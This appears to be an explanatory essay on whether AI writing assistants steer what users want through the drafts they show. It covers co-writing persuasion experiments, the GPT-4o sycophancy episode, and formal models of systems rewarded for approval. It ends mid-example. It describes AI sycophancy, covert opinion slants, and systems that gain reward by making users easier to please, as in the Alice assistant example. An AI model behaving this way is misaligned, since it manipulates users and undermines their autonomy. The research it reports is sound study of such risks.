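# How AI systems can steer what users want through the drafts they propose

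## What it means for a draft to change what someone wants

AI writing assistants propose text, which users accept, edit or reject. Some assistants finish a phrase as the user types, while others write a whole letter from a one-line request. A draft is any piece of text offered to the user, and the proposer is the AI system that generates the drafts and decides which ones the user sees. A proposer can generate far more drafts than anyone would read, so many are never shown. It is disputed whether choosing which drafts to show can change what users want as well as what they write.

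Suppose a town council plans to replace the parking on a resident's street with a cycle lane. She asks an assistant to help her write to the council but does not say which side she is on, partly because she has not decided. The proposer generates fifty drafts, of which twenty support the plan, twenty oppose it and ten ask the council to wait. It shows her three, all supporting the plan. She picks the friendliest, changes a sentence about her children and sends it.

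Three letters drawn at random from those fifty would all be supporting letters about 6% of the time, so one such set proves little. If thousands of undecided residents got sets like hers, the drafts would have a slant, which is a tendency to favour one opinion, topic or option, whether or not anyone intended it.

### From one draft to the next

The exchange is a loop that starts with her request, which leaves most things open. The proposer generates fifty candidate drafts and shows her three, which she accepts, edits or rejects. The software turns her response into an approval signal, meaning whatever the system records as her satisfaction, such as an acceptance, a thumbs-up or her return the next day. That signal shapes the next drafts she sees, and often those other people see.

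A system can select which drafts users see without a separate filtering step. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes two ways to select suggestions in coding tools. GitHub Copilot, as an outside programmer found in 2022, computed a score for each suggestion from eleven features and showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. The engineers at Cursor, a rival code editor, instead trained the model itself to stop producing suggestions that users reject. In a system built like Cursor's, an auditor would find no collection of withheld drafts, because the model has become unlikely to write them.

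The approval signal is often crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar loop built on a coding plugin. The plugin reports an acceptance when the user presses the Tab key, and a rejection when the user lets ten seconds pass or edits something else. It can therefore report the same rejection whether a programmer disliked the suggestion or just stopped to think. The signal also doesn't cover drafts the user never saw. The system can log that the resident accepted a supporting letter, but not that she might have preferred an opposing one.

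### How a model learns from approval

A language model writes by computing how probable each possible continuation of a text is and drawing on those probabilities. Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the very large set of internal numbers they depend on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. Engineers take a pre-trained model and train it further on a broad set of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function. When it includes users' acceptances or thumbs-up, the model learns from their approval.

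Cursor's engineers give a simplified version of their own reward. A suggestion that the programmer accepts scores 0.75, a suggestion that the programmer rejects scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected score of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

and so it pays to show the suggestion exactly when p is above 25%. The update follows a standard result, the policy gradient theorem:

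∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, π(a | s, θ) for the probability that the model makes suggestion a when the user's code is in state s, R for the score and J for the average score. An accepted suggestion changes the parameters so that the model is more likely to make it again, and a rejected one makes the model less likely to repeat it. The change grows with the size of the score. In September 2025, the model was handling over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

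That second number could have several explanations. The model may have become better at guessing, or it may make fewer suggestions when its confidence is low. Programmers may also have shifted towards the kind of code it suggests. That shift is probably negligible over a few hours of code completion, but the reward would be the same either way, because R depends only on whether someone accepted a suggestion, not on why. The ambiguity matters more when the drafts are letters about a cycle lane.

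### Four things that can change

A draft may change the text the resident sends, the opinion that text expresses, the attitude she holds afterwards, or the preference that guides her later choices. Evidence that it changed one of these is weak evidence that it changed the next.

A draft can easily change what someone writes without changing their opinion. If she had opposed the lane from the start and taken only the greeting and layout from a draft, much of her letter's form would have come from the assistant, but its position would still have been entirely hers.

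An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of something, and researchers usually measure it with a survey question. The letter is poor evidence of her attitude, since she may have sent it because it was ready and she was tired, without changing her mind. Someone has to ask her about her attitude separately, as researchers do in the experiments on co-writing with AI.

A preference is what she would choose or aim for among the options open to her. She could come to like the cycle lane more and still pick the parking when the council makes her choose. Survey answers and choices can even point in opposite directions. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes an experiment in which Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and also to put a cash value on each. About 41% chose the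 cleaner air but put the higher price on the computer. Anyone predicting these people's choices from their prices alone would have been wrong. A change in attitude is therefore evidence of a change in preference, but it does not prove one.

A draft can also change what someone wants even if she rejects it. Suppose the resident rejects all three drafts and writes her own letter against the lane, but picks up a worry about child cyclists from one of the drafts, and that worry decides her vote a year later. Her preference has changed, though her letter shows no trace of the drafts and the system has logged three rejections.

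### Where a slant comes from

A draft can be slanted without anyone intending it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that developers often train models to imitate human data, which contain manipulative behaviour that the models can pick up. The resident's draft could be slanted even if the training data contained no manipulation. If most letters to councils in the data came from cyclists' groups, the model might simply write that kind of letter best.

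Operators introduce other slants deliberately. The company that runs the assistant might have a stake in bicycle hire and instruct the proposer to favour cycle lanes. This is a familiar kind of persuasion using a new tool, and Carroll and colleagues set it aside to concentrate on influence that no designer intended.

A slant can also arise because it earns approval. One example is a recommender system, trained to keep people watching, that nudges users into a long video series, which they finish because they have already spent hours on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal,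 which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably made the shift larger. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The episode is good evidence that approval can reward a slant towards agreement, but it doesn't show whether users' wants changed, because OpenAI gives no measurement of what they wanted afterwards.

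The three letters on the resident's screen would look the same wherever their slant came from. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would have to examine the model as it was before training on approval, read the operator's instructions, and check whether the slant grows as that training continues. Mixed cases are also likely. For example, an operator might decide to reward the model for accepted drafts without choosing the slant that results.

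### Compared with what

Suppose the resident had no opinion on Monday, saw the drafts on Tuesday and supports the lane on Friday. Whether the drafts led her to support it depends on what she would have wanted on Friday had she never seen them. The difference between that and what she actually wants is the preference shift. Every claim of steering is a claim about this shift, but nobody can observe both preferences.

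The resident's opinion on Monday is a poor substitute for the opinion she would have held on Friday without the drafts. People change without being manipulated, as Carroll and colleagues observe, and many of the changes are good for them. A news recommender, for example, keeps its readers informed by updating their beliefs. The resident might have changed her mind after talking to a neighbour on Wednesday. A better baseline is an estimate of what Carroll and colleagues call "natural shifts", the changes a person would have gone through without the system. If the resident would have turned against the lane without the drafts, they could be the reason her opinion stayed the same all week.

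Experimenters estimate what people would have wanted without the drafts by randomly assigning some people to write with drafts and others to write without them, then comparing the groups. The average difference can be zero even if the drafts changed what everyone wanted, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. Comparing people who see the system's drafts with people who start from a blank page measures the effect of having drafts at all. Comparing them instead with people who see three letters drawn at random from the fifty isolates the effect of selection. The blank-page group still needs to write a letter, because writing about a cycle lane can settle someone's view even without drafts.

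### Whether there was a want to begin with

The comparison assumes that the resident would have wanted something. Slovic argues that when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people often form a preference while being asked for it. In his best-known evidence, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered pairs of bets to players in a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24; the other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Players chose the two about equally often. But when asked for a minimum selling price, about 88% priced the long shot higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. If the players had a fixed ranking, they should have ordered the bets the same way both times. Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could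 win and adjusting downwards, but give more weight to the odds when choosing.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while being asked or while choosing, so it depends on how the options are presented. If the resident's view of the lane is a constructed preference, the three letters helped form it and did not replace an earlier one. Comparing it with the view she might have formed without a draft still makes sense, but that view would also have been constructed.

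The economist Charles Plott took a different view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), which proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but early choices in an unfamiliar task may not reveal them. With enough incentive and experience, the person's choices come to reflect those preferences. In Plott's words, people "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice". A discovered preference is one that the person already had in some form and comes to know through experience and feedback. Drafts might serve as that practice. The resident might read a letter in favour of the lane, wince, and learn that she minds about the parking.

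The evidence does not fully support either idea. Slovic himself reports that experimenters eventually eliminated the casino pattern in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Sugden and his collaborators found that other departures from the standard theory of rational choice often persisted through repeated, paid experience.

*Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano, 2008) tests the two possibilities. In each of six rounds, two hundred students named the payment they would require to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade. They had been randomly assigned to small markets and saw their own market's price after each round. If the students were discovering their own tastes, average bids should have stayed similar across markets. Instead, differences between markets rose from 17% of the variation in bids in the first round, no more than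 chance would explain, to 57% in the sixth. Bids had moved towards the price each group saw, although that price carried no information about anyone's liking for vinegar. This counts against pure discovery, at least for a strange drink. The resident's feelings about her own street probably have a longer history, and a draft, unlike a price, gives reasons.

One view is that people who write with slanted AI drafts end up with opinions closer to the slant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes another view, that a system rewarded for users' approval over time earns more reward by making those users easier to please. A more hopeful view is that drafts help people find out what they want, because reacting to a concrete proposal is easier than describing a wish from scratch.

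## The view that writing with AI drafts changes people's minds

People tend to keep an option that is already ticked on a form. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, argue that a writing assistant can affect opinions in a similar way, by making some easier to express than those the writer has to put into her own words. They call this influence latent persuasion.

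In ordinary persuasion, someone writes a message and delivers it to an audience. Latent persuasion needs only a slanted model, because its users write the views it favours as their own. Users can see a ticked box, but they can't easily spot a slant from a few suggestions. If the three letters change the resident's mind about the cycle lane, she may remember only that she thought the matter through.

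### The social media experiment

Jakesch and colleagues tested the idea on 1,506 adults in the United States, who replied to a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 to write with one that criticised it. Both assistants used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. When a participant stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation of their text, which appeared letter by letter. Participants could accept it word by word, ask for a different one or keep typing.

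The slant came from instructions that participants never saw. The software prefixed their text with a line asking GPT-3 to explain why social media is good, or bad, for society. With that line alone, the model followed participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers had the software insert a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Raters judged that GPT-3 took the intended side in 86% of the full sentences it suggested and in 62% of its completions of sentences that participants had begun. Most products would have a much weaker slant, but the researchers wanted to find out how much influence was possible.

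A separate group of 500 judges labelled the opinion in each sentence of the posts. People who wrote alone argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Compared with them, people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The two assistants moved the posts in opposite directions, so the mere presence of an assistant can't explain these differences.

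Most participants did a good deal of the writing themselves, although they were paid and might have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant, wrote about 25% jointly with it and accepted 11.5% whole. About a quarter of participants accepted nothing, while a tenth let the model write more than three-quarters of their post. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, and the posts of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful people. Still, a wish to finish sooner is a poor explanation for the shift among people who took their time.

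In a survey afterwards, 35% of the participants who had written alone said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The researchers also report the shifts as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. It was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If attitudes followed a bell curve, a d of 0.22 would mean that a random user of the favourable assistant had about a 56% chance of liking social media more than a random person who wrote alone, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect on the posts was d = 0.5, or about 64% by the same calculation. The assistants therefore changed people's posts more than twice as much as their survey answers.

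Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant's suggestions matched their views, 10% disagreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. When the suggestions opposed their views, 30% disagreed, but more than half still called them balanced. About a third of the people who got matching suggestions thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about a fifth of those who got opposing ones.

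People may have adjusted their survey answers to please the researchers. To make this less likely, the researchers did not ask the main question immediately after the writing task. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. A bigger weakness is that the researchers did not record participants' opinions before the task. They worried that people would stick to whatever they had just declared, so they asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand. The assistants had affected those recollections too, by 14% of their standard deviation. The comparison between groups is still sound because participants were randomly assigned, but the division into people who agreed and disagreed with their assistant is only approximate.

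### Attitudes measured weeks earlier

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues addressed that weakness with two experiments in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Science Advances, March 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions.

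On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions supported than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also changed attitudes more than a list of the same arguments did, which suggests that the arguments alone didn't cause the shift. But people may have been more persuaded by the suggestions because they read them more closely. A list is easy to skim, while a suggestion appears where the writer is already looking and continues her sentence.

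About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. Because they chose this, they may differ from the group that wrote alone. They probably included a larger share of opponents of testing, since participants in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. If so, comparing them with everyone who wrote alone would make their shift look smaller than it was.

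In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. They randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who typed "In my view" when answering whether the death penalty should be illegal. The assistant continued the sentence by saying that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

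The attitudes of people who saw suggestions moved from their earlier answers towards the model's side, but those of the group without suggestions did not. The result no longer depends on people remembering what they used to think. It also extends the finding to subjects such as the death penalty, on which many people have probably held an opinion for years. The subject of the 2023 experiment was deliberately chosen to be less divisive.

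The researchers expected warnings to help, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. They told some participants before the task that the suggestions would be biased, and told others immediately afterwards that they had been. Neither warning reduced the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Naaman says "nothing helped". This may be because people who know the suggestions are slanted still have to work out which of their own thoughts came from them. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared alongside the suggestions.

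### How writing could change an attitude

These experiments show that attitudes changed, but not why. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team had not designed the experiments to identify a mechanism. At least four mechanisms could explain the change, and they lead to different expectations about who should be affected and when.

People may simply learn something from the suggestions. A resident who reads that a cycle lane would shorten the crossing outside the school has a new reason to support it. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole shift. If it did, the researchers would expect posts to move towards the model's side as the arguments accumulated, but the posts favoured that side from the first sentence. The static list's weaker effect is also evidence against information being the only cause. But a single good argument can persuade someone at once, so new information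 could still explain part of the shift.

A second possibility is self-perception. In a theory set out in 1972, the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people with no firm attitude work out what they think by observing their own behaviour, much as an outsider would. The resident looks at the letter she has just sent and concludes that she must favour the lane. This fits the strong influence that Jakesch and colleagues found among people who accepted many suggestions. It explains less well the shift among people who accepted nothing, unless the suggestions also changed what those people wrote in their own words.

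Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having acted against one's own attitude. If the resident disliked the lane but sent a letter supporting it, she can't unsend the letter, so she may relieve the discomfort by deciding that the lane is a good idea. In the classic test, researchers ask students to write an essay against their own view. They tell some students that they are free to refuse and direct the others to write. The students who were free to refuse should change their attitudes more, because they can't blame the researcher for what they wrote.

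The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports an attempt to repeat this result with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, using an essay in favour of higher tuition fees. Students who had a choice changed their attitudes no more than students who had none. However, students who wrote against their own view did change their attitudes more than students who wrote a neutral essay. Sleegers, one of the researchers, says that this change tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. Vaidis, another of the researchers, says that the results call into question whether this type of experiment provides robust evidence for dissonance.

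The disagreement matters less for AI drafts than for the theory. Whatever the cause, arguing for one side moved people's attitudes towards it, and latent persuasion depends on that effect. The absence of an effect of choice is also hard to explain by self-perception, since people should learn little about their own opinions from an essay they had to write.

The fourth candidate is biased scanning. Someone writing in support of a cycle lane searches her memory for reasons to support it, and when a survey asks for her opinion, those reasons come to mind first. A suggestion only has to start the search, so she needn't have chosen the side or accepted any text. This fits the results of the replication and the shift among people who refused every suggestion. It could also explain why warnings failed, since a warning about bias doesn't supply the reasons the writer never looked for. Biased scanning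 seems to fit the pattern best, though the evidence for it is indirect. If this explanation is right, asking people to list reasons for the other side before they answer the survey should undo much of the shift.

### What writers do when a suggestion appears

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied the writing process itself. They asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about social media with an assistant whose suggestions were either favourable to it or critical of it, using the platform from the 2023 experiment. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer replayed the session, pausing at key moments to ask what the person had been thinking. The researchers describe a three-stage process based on the answers.

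In the first stage, called attention capture, a suggestion appears while the writer is pausing to think, and she reads it instead of thinking. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." He began typing faster to keep the assistant from interrupting.

Agreement-governed inclusion comes next. The writer keeps a suggestion if she broadly agrees with it, and weak agreement can be enough. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others admired the prose and took it as a sign of expertise. Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything. Some came to trust the assistant enough to accept suggestions without reading them to the end.

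In the last stage, post-hoc personalization, the writer makes the suggestion her own by rewording it or adding an example from her life, but she usually keeps its main idea. One participant deleted "overall" from the assistant's claim that, overall, social media is good for society, because he was unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. People who disagreed with a suggestion often wrote a counterargument, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

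To see whether this pattern held more widely, the researchers analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and used a language model to sort the text into 20 topics. Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds, and the researchers estimate that participants spent at least 37 to 42 seconds of that time evaluating them.

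The suggested topics reappeared in what people wrote. In the group with the critical assistant, for example, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the final text. Participants had written about half of that text themselves. Across all topics and both assistants, a topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the final text and 51% of the variation in its share of the self-written text. Each suggestion a participant saw on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words on that topic in the post, and with 1.95 more words on it that the participant had typed unaided.

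Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the post by 3.97, and the odds that the participant wrote about it in their own words by 1.65. If 20% of people would have raised a topic anyway, then after seeing a suggestion about 50% would have it in their post and about 29% would write about it in their own words.

Some of this correlation must come from writers influencing the suggestions. The assistant continues whatever a person has written, so someone who starts on addiction will see more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections than people writing alone, while people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

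This helps explain how attitudes could shift in people who accepted none of the suggested text. They may still have spent several minutes developing the assistant's topics in their own words. Bhat and colleagues connect this to research on self-persuasion, which suggests that people find arguments more persuasive when they develop them themselves. They also point out that participants could reject any idea they saw but had no say over which ideas appeared. The resident likewise has no say over which three letters she is shown.

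### Slant that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, the researchers slanted the assistants themselves. A sceptic could accept every result and still doubt that ordinary assistants change anyone's mind, because nobody tells ordinary assistants to take a side. This objection is much weaker if ordinary assistants are slanted too.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, looked for slant in nine language models from five families, including Llama, Gemma and GPT. On 13 contested topics, they asked the models to turn human-written arguments into social media posts and to improve existing posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Improving posts is a realistic task, because for more than two years LinkedIn offered a feature that did this.

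A set of classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's. For the main results they kept only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side, assuming that people would rarely publish a post that contradicted their own view. On most topics, the average moved in one direction. More emphatic wording alone would not explain this, because it would have raised the scores of supporting posts and lowered those of opposing posts, so the changes would largely have cancelled out. Google's Gemma 3, for example, shifted the posts it improved in favour of feminism and against atheism. The Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the researchers work, adds that models tended to push posts towards gun control and marijuana legalisation and away from the death penalty.

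A model's stated opinion is only a rough guide to how it will edit. The correlation between the opinions the models expressed and the slants they introduced was 0.41. When asked about atheism, the models expressed a favourable opinion, but they tended to edit posts against it.

An operator can also create a slant on a subject that its instructions never mention. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain posts, and tried it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Most of Grok's claims about the pro-life posts supported them, compared with 35% of its claims about the pro-choice posts. The researchers traced the imbalance to a general guideline about challenging mainstream narratives. Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Grok was explaining other people's posts, not drafting new ones, but a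 similar instruction could presumably slant drafts too.

Other researchers have found unprompted changes in different directions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Among participants who used a model extensively, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral. But participants with access to the model chose how much to use it, and those with no firm answer may have used it more. The researchers also had models revise 2021 essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

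People may not catch changes like these. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues. They then received an AI version based on their stance, notes or text, and were asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph. Readers judged writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped. In a follow-up, pop-up warnings that AI can have such effects did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it.

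About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The AI may have expressed what they meant more clearly than they could, or they may have read its version and come to believe it was what they had meant all along.

Ordinary assistants produce slanted text, and people readily accept AI text as their own. But these weaker slants may not move attitudes as far as the deliberate ones did. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured texts, not the attitudes of people who had used them. A direct test would randomly assign people to write with either an ordinary assistant or one whose drafts had been balanced on the topic, and would measure their attitudes weeks before and again afterwards. The effect might be too small to detect in a single session, but Jakesch and colleagues note that people use real assistants repeatedly, that millions use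 the same model, and that other people read what they write.

Tsirtsis and colleagues studied that last route with a model from mathematical sociology. Each person's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. At every step it becomes a weighted average of the opinion they began with and the opinions they perceive around them:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, λ is the weight people give to their starting opinion, Wᵢⱼ is person j's influence on person i, and f is the change the AI makes to an opinion before others read it. Suppose that the AI moves every post part of the way towards a fixed position ν, so that f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, with m between 0 and 1. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence, the average opinion starts at x̄₀ and settles at the value x̄ for which

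x̄ = λx̄₀ + (1 − λ)[mx̄ + (1 − m)ν]

Solving this for the overall shift gives

x̄ − x̄₀ = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × (1 − m)(ν − x̄₀)

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − x̄₀), is the average change the AI makes to people's starting opinions in a single edit. The network multiplies that change by the fraction before it. Suppose the average opinion of the cycle lane in the resident's town starts at 0.40, slightly against, and everyone uses an assistant with ν = 0.70 and m = 0.8. One edit raises the average post by 0.06. If λ is 0.2, the fraction is about 2.2, and the town's average opinion eventually rises by 0.13 to 0.53, slightly in favour.

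In simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom edited their posts with AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off change. That figure probably depends on people being very easily influenced. In the formula above, the multiplier is always below (1 − λ)/λ, so it can reach 8.9 only if people give their starting opinion a weight of about 0.1 or less. The formula is only a guide here, because the simulations used less regular transformations estimated from real edits.

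The model also leaves out the effect that Jakesch and colleagues measured. In the model, an AI edit changes the minds of readers, who take the edited post for its author's real opinion, but never the mind of the author. The resident could write her own letter without any help and still be swayed by her neighbours' AI-edited letters.

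## The view that a system rewarded for approval gains by making users easier to please

A drafting assistant can earn more approval if it writes better drafts, or if its users come to want drafts that are easier to write. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar argument about social media in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. To choose which posts to show, companies typically use algorithms designed to maximise clicks. Russell argued that such an algorithm can get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict than by only showing them what they already like.

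*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes Stuart Russell as saying in a 2019 talk that reinforcement learning "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". In his BBC Reith Lectures two years later, he said that people with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable, according to the New Statesman (2021). If they are, an algorithm that made people more extreme would get more clicks, even though nobody had designed it to have that effect.

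However, a user's predictability alone does not earn the assistant approval. A resident who rejects every letter about the cycle lane is perfectly predictable but gives it no approval. The assistant gains only if she becomes more likely to accept something it can write. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an incentive to shift users' preferences "so they are easier to satisfy".

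Applied to drafts, the argument has three premises: drafts affect what users want, what users want affects how much approval the system gets later, and training finds policies (rules for what the system does in each situation) that exploit both facts. These premises can hold even if nobody chose a slant for the drafts and the system has no wishes of its own.

The co-writing experiments support the claim that drafts affect users, or at least their attitudes. They also offer some evidence that wants affect approval, since people in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. An assistant that persuaded those people would probably have had more of its text accepted. But it could have gained as much by adopting their position, which is usually easier than changing someone's mind. A system gains more approval by changing the user only if some wants are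 harder to satisfy than others even after the system has adapted to them.

### Two conditions on a diagram

Carey and colleagues show how to check for such an incentive without knowing how a system works internally. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the system's decision, another for the score it maximises, and the rest for other features of the world.

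In the resident's case, the decision is which drafts to show. One arrow runs from that decision to her later opinion of the lane, and another from that opinion to her approval. A third runs directly from the decision to her approval, because a well-written letter pleases her whatever she thinks of the lane.

According to the researchers, a social media system that maximises clicks has an incentive to control users' opinions when the posts it selects influence those opinions and the changed opinions influence clicks. On the diagram, these influences are the arrows from the decision to opinion and from opinion to the score, and removing either arrow removes the incentive. The researchers see little hope of stopping content from influencing opinion, so they propose changing the objective instead.

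Their formal definition uses a hypothetical. Let U be the total score and X the feature in question, here the resident's opinion. Suppose that the system makes its best decision, but that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. Call the resulting score U(X_d). There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some situation c that can actually arise and some alternative d give

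E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c]

For example, suppose the assistant shows the resident three neutral letters. The formula compares her expected approval of them with the approval she would give them if her opinion had shifted as much as it would have after reading three supporting letters. If the two differ, the choice of drafts affects the score partly through her opinion.

This definition leaves out things that would help a system but that the system can't bring about. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, and an earlier definition by Everitt and others counted the resignation as an incentive even if no move could cause it. Likewise, the assistant might get more approval on days when the resident has slept well, but this definition excludes her sleep because no arrow leads to it from the drafts.

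A path on the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The researchers prove that at least one set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces a control incentive if there is a path, and that none does if there is no path. Suppose the assistant writes supporting and opposing letters equally well, and the resident approves 80% of them whichever side she is on. The drafts may still change her opinion, but the change doesn't affect the score. Establishing whether an incentive exists requires measuring how approval varies with what people want.

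### A model in which wants can change

The diagram's definitions cover a single decision, whereas an assistant may write for the same person for years. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of repeated decisions, the Markov decision process. That model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The extended version, called a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, lets the person's reward function change too. It consists of

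M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩

S is the set of states of the outside world, which can include details such as which letters the resident has already sent. A is the set of actions the system could take, such as showing a particular draft. Θ is the set of cognitive states the resident could be in. T gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action. R gives the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give what happened.

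A person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how she scores an outcome, such as her beliefs and emotions. If the resident approves a letter on Friday only because she is tired, her θ has changed, though her preference about the lane may not have. The model therefore covers more than changes in preference. The researchers accept this because methods that learn from people's feedback can't reliably separate preferences from the other things that affect that feedback.

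Once scores can change, an objective has to specify whose scores count. Under the one that the researchers call real-time reward, each step counts at the score the person gives it at the time. Over a horizon of H steps, the system maximises the expected value of

U = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), with t running from 0 to H − 1

They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. An assistant rewarded for the total number of drafts users accept over many rounds would use it too.

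Real-time reward goes by what people want now, which seems respectful but can reward a system for changing what they want. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training has rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produces more of that than nagging her about vegetables. So the assistant soothes her, she goes back to fast food, and she really is satisfied. She might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help, but the reward counts only her later satisfaction.

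### Bob and the conspiracy theories

A simpler example shows the incentive in numbers. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the system's actions as follows.

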